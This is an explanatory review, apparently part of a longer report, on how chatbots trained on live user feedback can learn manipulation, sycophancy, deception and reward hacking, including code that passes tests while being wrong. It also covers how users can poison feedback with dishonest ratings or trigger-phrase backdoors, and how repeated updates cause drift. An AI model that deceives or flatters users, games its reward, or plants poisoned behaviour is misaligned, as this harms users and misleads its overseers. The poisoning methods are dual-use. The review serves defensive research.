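These results are less surprising given how the researchers simulated the users. In the overspending scenarios, for example, they told the model playing a gameable user that this person wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The booking tool failed every time. In the advice setting, users who tried the harmful activity had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. A capable training algorithm should learn to encourage harm when given such a reward, but this does not show how often real people would reward it.

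Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. They wanted to know whether manipulation can emerge under plausible conditions, not how common it would be. They mainly reply that it can emerge even if only a small minority of users reward bad behaviour, and they give several reasons to expect such a minority. Some people like having their biases confirmed, or rate an answer before they feel its effects. Others can't see what an agent did on their behalf, and a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. Testing this on real people would have meant repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might encourage them to take drugs.

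The reply works well for bookings, because even sensible users can't accurately rate an error that is hidden from them. The experiment therefore doesn't need to assume that users are gullible. The therapy result requires stronger assumptions, namely that vulnerable users would reward harmful answers fairly consistently and that the model could recognise those users.

Real conversations offer some support for both conditions. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations. Some users asked permission for everyday decisions or wrote that the chatbot knew better than they did, clues similar to those in the simulated notes. Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices. But one in 300 is well below the 2% that Williams and colleagues tested, and a vulnerable user won't necessarily give a thumbs-up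 to harmful advice.

The same study suggests that a broader reward would push less hard in this direction. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers, such as ones that make a value judgement on the user's behalf. They sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected those that scored highest with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering responses. That is probably better than raw approval would have done, but it also means the preference model offered little protection.

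Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm came from Chai and Replika, companion apps known to optimise for user feedback. This is weak evidence that the training caused those responses. Nobody has shown that it did, and companion apps may attract more lonely and distressed people than other chatbots do.

### Ordinary audiences can reward deception too

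A better answer to the objection is to train on simulated people who were not told to want something harmful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 varied characters, who read two messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained each model on the majority's choices. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

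Harmful content increased in nine of ten cases, which covered five kinds of content in each of two models, Qwen and Llama. Some of the large percentage increases reflect small counts. Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose by 57% in one version, from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The only decrease was in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

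The Qwen version whose misrepresentation rose 57% won only 50.1% of its sales contests against the untrained model, so the false claims gained it almost nothing. Some of the increase may be a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a successful way of persuading people. Llama's gain in sales appeal, though, carried over to human readers, who chose the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

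El and Zou's results weaken the objection about gameable users, because ordinary preferences were enough to produce some deception. The effects also appear much smaller than in the therapy experiment. However, GPT-4o-mini simulated the customers, and simulated users tend to be easier to please than real ones.

### Does each reward hack become a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is misleading. Real programmers have work to finish and won't put up with an agent that only appears to help. They reason that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. "Each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", which engineers can use to fix the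 training system.

This argument is fairly strong for coding, because Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a programmer can delete bad code or complain about it. But it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and a reward hack is a case where the reward doesn't.

A hack becomes a bug report only if someone looks at evidence that the reward leaves out. Cursor's engineers found the clarifying questions because they were watching the editing rate. Broken tool calls could also annoy users, but the pipeline discarded those examples, along with any evidence of the annoyance. Meta's researchers also looked beyond the reward when they read their chatbot's responses and counted how often it said "bye".

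Hidden failures are harder to catch, even in code. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which Williams and colleagues cite in their defence, compared real human evaluators' judgements with the correct answers before and after a model went through ordinary RLHF. On programming tasks, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its code also became less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. A programmer using Cursor has longer to notice a fault than an evaluator does, but most feedback arrives within an hour, too early to reflect a fault that surfaces weeks later.

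The same delay affects advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a shopping assistant that could see the details of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. They trained one version on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the chat, and another on ratings given after the simulated customers saw the likely outcome of their purchase. In the simulations, a model trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

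The researchers then tested the two versions on 200 real people, who rated the assistant once after the chat and again after finding out whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
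| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Decisions were scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one at a good price. On average, people advised by the version trained on immediate ratings would have done better to buy nothing, yet a company comparing ratings at the end of the chat would have seen a tie. The participants weren't unusually vulnerable. Their ratings didn't reflect the difference because they couldn't check the product before rating the assistant.

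Liang and colleagues could reveal the outcome within minutes because the shop was imaginary. Developers rarely learn what happened after someone changed jobs or ended a relationship on a chatbot's advice, so they may have no later rating to collect.

Even a later rating may not help with flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the one that disagreed with them. Its answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view, so users received less of the information that might have led them to object. In the Claude data, most users who acted on a false belief the chatbot had validated went on believing it, so a developer who followed their feedback would keep reinforcing this behavior.

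Users exposed the flattery in GPT-4o through public complaints rather than their ratings. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it a "bug in ChatGPT's personality" and noted how many journalists were already asking about it. The outcry depended on flattery so blatant and widespread that people could compare examples. If a model flattered only the 2% of users who welcomed it, the other 98% would see no flattery to complain about.

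## How users can poison the feedback

A model can learn harmful behaviour even when users rate its answers sincerely. In feedback poisoning, users instead give dishonest ratings to change how the model answers other people. For example, a company might do this to make a chatbot praise its product, or a speculator might do it to make the chatbot report a market crash that never happened.

People have attacked feedback systems on live products before. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes "feedback weaponization", in which people abuse feedback tools to get good content classified as abusive, sometimes to hurt a competitor or take revenge. Those attacks targeted classifiers, which only sort content into categories. Changing what a language model writes is harder, because a rating can only make one of the model's own answers more or less likely.

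### Attackers who write the training data

Most research on poisoning preference data assumes a more powerful attacker, who can write the answers in the training data as well as the ratings. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned examples to two public preference datasets, making up 1% to 5% of the data. These examples favoured answers that mentioned a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. The researchers trained a reward model on the poisoned data, then repeatedly trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on whichever of its answers the reward model scored highest.

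They tried 24 combinations of target, opinion and dataset. In 18 of them, the model expressed the attacker's opinion more and more often, reaching at least a tenth of its answers after three rounds. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with the target. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a standard accuracy check would have missed the attack.

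Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested 22 models with a trigger, a phrase in the prompt that switches on the planted behaviour. With 3% of the data poisoned, the trigger increased how often models mentioned a chosen name by between less than 1 and 82 percentage points. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average effect was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The effect also grew quickly with the amount of poisoned data. For Llama-3-8B, mentions of Tesla rose about fourfold with each extra percentage point of poisoned data, according to a formula the researchers fitted.

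### An attack using only questions and ratings

An ordinary user can choose the question and the rating, but the model writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this limited control is enough to poison the feedback. The attacker asks questions that sometimes lead the model to give an unwanted answer, and rates that answer highly when it appears.

The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which the attacker supplied 200. The rest came from a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers trained the models with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings.

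They first measured an upper bound by giving the attacker privileged access to write false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. So preference training can change what a model states as fact, as well as its tone. An attacker with an ordinary account had less success:

| Target | False or insecure option chosen in multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
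|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% contained the flaw |

The multiple-choice results are less alarming than they look. Each question had two options, so random guessing would pick the false one half the time. A score of 51% may reflect uncertainty about whether the animal existed rather than a learned false claim. People also rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked what the animal was, the model gave its original answer. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples, half of the total, false claims appeared in 16% of open-ended answers.

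The code result is more worrying because the planted flaw did carry over to open-ended requests. It turned off a check that protects a program's connections from interception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this attack worked better because the model could already write such code and only had to do so more often, whereas the invented animals contradicted its earlier training. If so, dishonest ratings are most dangerous when they reinforce bad behavior the model already produces.

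The attack was also much weaker with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. The effect was about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. This is a small fraction of the effect with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

A general benchmark would not have exposed any of this. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it. Scores were similarly stable after the ordinary user's attacks.

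### Why honest ratings may not outvote the attacker

Even when a company has millions of honest users, a few hundred dishonest ratings can outweigh the honest ones on a subject that few users rate. Suppose a chatbot collects a million ratings, of which 30 concern a small company's product. An attacker who adds 100 ratings of answers about that product supplies only 0.01% of all ratings but 77% of those on the subject. The 999,970 ratings on other subjects, such as recipes and homework, do little to correct what the model learns about the product.

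Hillel and colleagues found some evidence for this in their test on financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones push it in unrelated directions.

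Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 malicious documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents weren't enough. When they fine-tuned an existing model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 also made little difference.

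Those attackers wrote the poisoned text themselves, so the figure of 250 is weak evidence of how many ratings an ordinary user would need. A trigger phrase is also an extreme case of a rare subject, because honest examples almost never contain it. On a popular subject, honest ratings would counteract the poisoned ones.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), however, cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may need to add many examples to mislead RLHF. Fu and colleagues varied the amount of poison within one dataset, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and their results don't show which matters more. The most useful measure for a developer is probably the attacker's share of the ratings on a particular subject, which can be high even when the attacker submits few ratings in total.

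### From a small experiment to a live product

OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings in training shows that ordinary users can influence the weights of a very large product, but it doesn't show that this attack would work there. Hillel and colleagues trained small open models, and they contacted major AI companies about the problem but attacked no live product. When they asked GPT-5 for the unwanted answers, it produced them 43% of the time, but they couldn't train it on the ratings.

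The simulated honest users also made the attack easier, because their ratings came from a general dataset that is unlikely to contain anything about an invented animal. Real users ask about the stock market every day, and many would object to a false report of a crash.

Companies may also process ratings in ways that weaken the attack. A developer that trains on a random tenth of its ratings would use about 20 of an attacker's 200. Training a reward model on the ratings, as Meta did with hearts, adds a step that Hillel and colleagues didn't test. Companies may also have private filters, which the researchers couldn't evaluate. The experiment shows that an ordinary account can be enough to change a small model, but it didn't measure how many ratings it would take to change ChatGPT.

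### Filtering out dishonest users

The best-tested defence is to judge users by their whole record instead of judging each rating separately. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tested this on a classifier that learns from users which text is safe. With half the users acting as trolls, filtering by user cut the classifier's error rate from 31% to 12%. Shuster and colleagues planned to use this type of filter for BlenderBot 3.

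Xu and colleagues then applied one to the chatbot's real feedback. They trained a model on part of the ratings, used it to predict the others, and removed users whose ratings disagreed with the predictions too often. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. The gain may have been small partly because much of the feedback was already honest. Even in conversations that the researchers classed as adversarial, crowdworkers judged 81% of the messages users had liked to be good, compared with 36% of the messages users had marked as off topic. Ignoring everyone who was rude to the chatbot would therefore discard a lot of sincere feedback.

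A careful attacker could pass this filter. Suppose someone rates 1,800 answers honestly and 200 dishonestly. At most a tenth of their ratings would look suspicious, and honest users often disagree with other people too. When BlenderBot users called messages nonsensical, crowdworkers judged 53% of those messages to be good. In the 2022 tests, filtering by user failed against trolls who lied only about the hardest cases. The filter also removes honest people with unusual views, because a user who consistently dislikes what most people like looks the same as a troll.

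A company can cap each account's influence without judging whether the user is honest. If it counted at most five ratings per account on any one subject, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings. That would be a real obstacle for one person but a minor one for an organised group. The cap would also discard most of the feedback from a nurse who had carefully rated hundreds of answers about drug doses.

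A stricter defence is for the developer to ignore a rating until users with no apparent connection have rated similar answers the same way. This would stop a lone attacker, but it works least well on rare subjects, where poisoning is easiest. A patient who corrects an answer about an uncommon disease may be the only honest user to rate answers on that subject, in which case the correction would have no effect. Coordinated accounts could still supply the required agreement.

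### Filtering out suspicious examples

A developer can also look for unusual requests, since an attacker often needs one to make the model say something false. Removing ratings on such requests would make the attack harder, but it would also remove honest ratings from people writing fiction, playing games or testing the model, who often ask for false statements too.

Automatic detection has a mixed record against stronger attackers. Baumgärtner and colleagues found poisoned answers hard to detect because they closely resembled the originals. In tests on image generators, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that a statistical detector caught fewer poisoned examples than random flagging would have. An attacker with an ordinary account can't edit the model's answers this way, so those attacks may be easier to detect.

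A developer who has some trusted data can compare the rest with it. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) explain that untrusted data can bias the result a lot only if it differs enough from the trusted data to be separated out. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested a version of this by having a reward model trained without the poisoned data choose among the poisoned model's answers. It chose few that mentioned the target until most of the available answers did. They only simulated the choices and didn't train on them. This defence could also discard honest feedback on anything the trusted data doesn't cover, such as a dialect or a new medical treatment.

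Changing the training algorithm has helped less so far. Fu and colleagues tested a version of DPO designed for noisy ratings, and it reduced the average effect of one attack only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. An attacker's ratings all point the same way, so they don't partly cancel out as random mistakes do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO meant to withstand a limited number of deliberately reversed preferences. That protection may not carry over directly to attackers with ordinary accounts, because they add new examples instead of reversing other people's.

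Checking facts addresses the harm more directly. Before training, a developer could compare highly rated answers with reliable sources and run a security scanner on code. Before release, it could ask the new model about subjects where ratings had suddenly increased, which would reveal more than a general benchmark. These checks work for planted false claims and known security flaws, but a developer can't use them to tell whether praise for a soft drink is sincere.

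If another language model checks the feedback, gaps in its own knowledge become a problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred original answers to deliberately damaged copies, so it can catch some falsehoods when a correct answer is available for comparison. But a checker may reject a valid complaint about an error it couldn't have fixed itself. Likewise, if the stock market really did fall 9% this morning, a checker with last month's information would discard the honest ratings along with the fake ones.

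## How repeated updates can make a model drift

A model can also get worse when all its users rate honestly and each update looks harmless. Drift is a gradual change in behaviour over many updates that nobody chose, and it has at least three possible causes:

- New training weakens behaviour that earlier training produced, such as refusing to help with fraud.
- A new version attracts some users and puts others off, so the next batch of feedback comes from different people with different requests.
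- People who use the model come to want something different from it.

Drift caused by forgetting needs a different remedy from drift caused by a change in users. If a chatbot has lost its trained ability to refuse, its developer can train it on refusals again, but that won't help if the users who valued candid answers have left.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

*Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies update deployed models repeatedly because users' topics and tastes change. Retraining each time on everything collected so far costs too much, so companies continue training on a smaller set of examples, which may make the model lose earlier habits.

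Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on public datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each response for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through a dataset called Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A second dataset, Dolly, had a similar but somewhat weaker effect. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst affected.

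Adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 did no better.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training towards helpfulness may conflict with refusing. Both models are now old, and a company updating its own model can do more than mix in a few hundred refusals, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But a developer can't assume that training on harmless data will preserve refusals.

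### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses seems to do less damage than the supervised fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues used. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a model with 3 billion parameters on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. They then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was maths.

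Reinforcement learning may cause less drift than fine-tuning on examples because it reweights responses the model already gives. Suppose a task accepts any even number, and a model answers 4 in 60% of cases, 8 in 20% and 3 in 20%. Rewarding correct answers removes the 3 and keeps the ratio of 4s to 8s the same, so the model answers 4 in 75% of cases and 8 in 25%. Fine-tuning on examples that all answer 2 would also make the model correct, but it would move the model to an answer it never gave before.

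Models forgot more the further they moved from their original versions. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models. Fine-tuning the image model on the correct labels closest to its existing answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the distance a model moves seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

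Lai and colleagues had argued that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model also learns from bad answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with four algorithms. One that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as one that also penalised mistakes. An algorithm that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. In 2026, Dong and colleagues' text-game experiments also supported training on a model's own responses.

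These results are encouraging for live training loops, but the experiments had important differences from them. Each of Shenfeld and colleagues' models learned one task with a right-or-wrong reward, and none of the benchmarks tested refusals. The team also didn't study reinforcement learning on responses from a slightly older version of the model, which a live product may have to use.

Forgetting less also doesn't protect a model from changes that the reward encourages. Meta's reward model for hearts scored refusals low, so a policy that earns more hearts while changing as little as possible may still refuse less often.

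The usual remedy for forgetting over many updates is rehearsal, which mixes a small store of old examples into each round of training. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues note that a few stored examples represent past data less well as more of it accumulates. Penalties on changing important weights also become less useful over long sequences of updates, because the accumulated constraints make the model too rigid. Their method, which compresses old data into a few synthetic examples, performed better than storing real ones, but only on small text-classification tasks.

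### What a KL penalty limits

If forgetting depends on how far a model moves, a KL penalty should help, since it limits movement away from a reference version. But the penalty is an average over the training prompts. If 2% of conversations have a KL divergence of 2 and the rest don't change, the average is only 0.04. A model could therefore behave very differently from the reference version with a few vulnerable users while the penalty stays small.

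The choice of reference matters even more. Developers usually use the version of the model that training started from. In a live loop, each update starts from the model that the last update produced, so the reference resets every time.

Suppose a model gives an agreeable reply 20% of the time and a candid one otherwise, and the agreeable reply earns 0.02 more reward. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.02/0.1), or about 1.22. One update therefore raises the agreeable reply's share from 20% to about 23%.

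If the reference stays at the original model, the share remains at 23% however often the developer retrains. If each update uses the previous version as its reference, every update multiplies the odds by 1.22, and the share reaches 65% after ten updates and 93% after twenty. In that case, n updates have the same result as a single update with a penalty of β/n, so the limit on total movement disappears as updates accumulate.

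Each update would look unremarkable, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.005 from the previous version, but after twenty updates the divergence from the original model is about 1.27.

Keeping the original reference forever also limits how far the model can improve. A developer could instead move the reference only occasionally, after a thorough review, and keep measuring the distance from the original.

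### When a model changes its own data

The reward stayed the same throughout that example, but in a live product it comes from users, and what they reward may depend on which version of the model they have been using.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, which affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the results, the model learns partly from the effects of the bank's earlier decisions.

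The same thing could happen with a chatbot's agreeableness. Suppose that when the current model's agreeableness is a, its users want a level of 0.3 + 0.5a. People who have never used an agreeable model want 0.3, and getting used to one makes them want more. The developer trains each version to match what users of the previous version want. Starting from 0, the first update gives 0.3. Users of that version want 0.3 + 0.15, so the second update gives 0.45, and the third gives 0.525. The level approaches 0.6, which is twice what users wanted at first and the point at which they want what they already have.

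More generally, if users want s + b·a, retraining settles at s/(1 − b), provided that b is between −1 and 1. The closer b is to 1, the further the model drifts. With s = 0.3 and b = 0.8, it settles at 1.5. At b = 1, the level rises by 0.3 at every update and never settles, and above 1 the increases keep growing. At b = −1, users react against whatever they have, and the model alternates between 0 and 0.3.

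Perdomo and colleagues prove a broader version of this condition. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/L

Here ε measures how much the data shifts when the model's parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and L (β in the paper) limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. For the squared error in the agreeableness example, γ and L are equal, so ε must be below 1, which matches the condition on b. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the loss of a large neural network generally lacks the required curvature.

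The example also assumes that users adjust fully before the next update. Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours, and people's tastes probably don't change that fast. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes versions of the theory that allow for effects over time and for users who lose trust after bad predictions.

The average level of agreement that users want from a chatbot can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of the users want a level of 0.2 and half want 0.8, for an average of 0.5. If those who want 0.2, because they prefer candour, leave until they make up only 30% of users, the average rises to 0.62. At 10%, it is 0.74. The developer would see this in the feedback as growing demand for agreement.

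### Why a stable point need not be good

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces. In the agreeableness example, a survey taken when the model is at 0.6 would show that the product matches its users' wishes perfectly, but it couldn't show that the same people used to want half as much agreeableness.

A stable point may not give the smallest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. In one version of their example, predicting a 75% chance of heads makes the true chance 75%, so the forecast is stable. Predicting 83% raises the true chance to only about 77%. That forecast is less accurate about the odds, but its average squared error is lower because it makes the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

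In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic about retraining. He shows that it can recover the part of people's behaviour that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's influence is much larger. For example, if clicks on a platform were 90% due to its ranking and 10% due to quality, repeated retraining would eventually rank items by quality.

But this result concerns only the order of items, and the problem in the agreeableness example is the amount of agreeableness. The order can change too if the model influences users' desire for some qualities more than others. Suppose users first want 0.5 of accuracy and 0.3 of agreeableness, and using the model increases only their desire for agreeableness, with b = 0.5. Accuracy stays at 0.5 while agreeableness settles at 0.6, so the quality they originally wanted less ends up higher.

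Hardt also shows that a penalty can control the feedback. The table shows the agreeableness example with a penalty half as strong as the main training goal. One version penalizes the model for moving away from the previous checkpoint, and the other for moving away from the original.

| Update | No penalty | Penalty relative to previous checkpoint | Penalty relative to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
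| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.422 | 0.289 |
| Eventually | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.300 |

Resetting the reference slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. Keeping the original reference brings the model to 0.3, the value users wanted at first. The match is exact only when the penalty equals b, and a stronger penalty would leave the model below 0.3.

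A developer could in principle estimate b from two updates. Without a penalty, the first update raises the level by 0.3 and the second by 0.15, so b is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5. Hardt warns that this calculation fails without further assumptions if users' wishes or their sensitivity to the model are also changing for other reasons. Such changes are likely in a real product.

### Hidden incentives to change the users

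Changes in users can be a side effect of retraining, but they can also become a way for a system to score better. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. The audience can change because some people leave or those who stay develop new interests.

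Such an incentive may have no effect for a long time. An algorithm that considers only the reward for its current action usually doesn't learn to make its audience more predictable for the sake of later rewards. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden in that case and show that a change elsewhere in the training process can reveal it.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between two actions. One earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next reward by a full point. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the immediate reward, and those trained with a simple policy gradient took the extra half point, as intended. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth of the agents with copies of the best, many agents in large groups gave up the half point. The outer loop favoured agents that were benefiting from their own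 earlier choices, although nobody had changed the reward. Even without an outer loop, agents trained with Q-learning mostly gave up the half point in three of five runs, so training on immediate rewards alone doesn't reliably stop agents from acting to raise later rewards.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but also made its audience and their interests change faster. The researchers tried to remove the incentive to change the environment by moving the learners between copies of it, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. The researchers had programmed recommendations to affect readers, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how strongly real readers would respond.

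Choosing which checkpoint to release could act as an outer optimization loop for a chatbot. Suppose a company trains candidate models on ratings of single answers, then releases the one that brings the most users back. If one candidate makes users more dependent on it during the test, they may return more often, and the company may select it even though the training reward never included return visits. A longer A/B test would make the dependence easier to notice, but would also give it more time to raise that candidate's return rate.

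### Whose preferences count?

People often want a tutor or a therapist to change them, so removing every incentive to influence users may not be the right solution. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which preferences a system should serve when its own actions can alter them.

In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health. Alice would end up sincerely satisfied, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

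In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but enjoys once he believes them. If the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, the first exposure scores −100 points and each later one scores +100. Converting him therefore raises the total score over any period of three steps or more.

Scoring everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because it ignores his initial objection. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this approach, since people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

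Using Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep him that way and may draw him back if he begins to doubt. Collecting new preferences wouldn't necessarily help, because once Bob has been converted, he will say that he wants more conspiracy theories. Initial preferences can also be mistaken. In another example, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that followed this ambition would push him into it.

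Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Most can still reward unwanted influence, and the more cautious ones often prevent the system from doing anything useful. One would let the system act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. Nor can the mathematics alone determine whether influence is unwanted, because the same numbers could describe a student who dislikes a subject at first and later comes to love it.

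The agreeableness example has the same ambiguity, because users' ratings would look the same under two explanations. Users may have moved from 0.3 to 0.6 because a warmer chatbot made it easier to ask embarrassing medical questions, in which case their later preference may be the better guide. Or they may have become less able to tolerate disagreement.

### Evidence from live language models

Most of the evidence that models change their users' feedback over repeated updates comes from theory and simulation. Perdomo and colleagues ran their experiments on real credit data but simulated how applicants would respond. Krueger and colleagues used a toy recommender, and the arguments by Hardt and by Carroll and colleagues rest on mathematics and invented examples. In late 2022, the newsletter Interconnects compared the possible effect to that of a billboard that changes what people buy two weeks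 later. It added that machine learning systems did not yet work this way, although nothing in their structure prevented it.

None of these works followed one language model through many live updates. Meta's account of 15 versions of its character chatbot comes closer, but the company was changing its training methods along the way, so it is unclear from the results what was drift and what was deliberate redesign. One of Meta's reward models went out of date within about two months, which new users, changed tastes or the newer chatbot's different responses could each explain.

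In an experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were right in a dispute. This doesn't establish whether such effects last, or whether they build up as a model learns from the people it has influenced. Some users found GPT-5 cold after the more flattering GPT-4o, perhaps because they had grown used to flattery, but they may always have preferred a warmer chatbot.

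A study could separate these explanations by following the same people for months and keeping a randomly chosen group on an old version. If only the people who received the updates came to want more agreement, the updates would be the likely cause. Giving every version the same set of requests would show how much the model itself had changed.

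## How developers and regulators check each update

A release gate is the set of tests that a new checkpoint must pass before all users receive it. In the fullest version, the developer first runs fixed tests, has experts use the model and runs a small A/B test. The developer then releases the model in stages, monitors it and keeps an older version ready in case something goes wrong.

### What each stage can catch

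Developers start with fixed tests because these are easy to run and repeat. Giving every candidate the same questions and tasks quickly exposes a lost skill, a broken output format or a known safety failure. Jackson and colleagues describe only this check between training a Composer checkpoint and releasing it. They run the checkpoint on Cursor's test suites and release it if there are no significant regressions.

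Fixed tests can't detect behaviour that their questions don't trigger. They also become less reliable when a developer uses them to choose among many candidate models, and GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month. If twenty candidates are equally good and a test's random error has a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points above that model's true level on average, which could hide a real loss of that size.

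Experts then use the candidate much as customers would. They can notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, such as an odd tone, but they can't measure how often rare failures occur. If 0.4% of a model's answers are bad, a tester who reads 200 of them has a 55% chance of finding at least one. If 0.9% are bad, the chance is 84%. Finding a bad answer is therefore only weak evidence of which of the two rates the model has.

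A small A/B test shows how people react to an update while doing their own work, so it can catch a model that scores well but annoys its users. It misses faults that users like or don't notice, and those that develop after the test ends.

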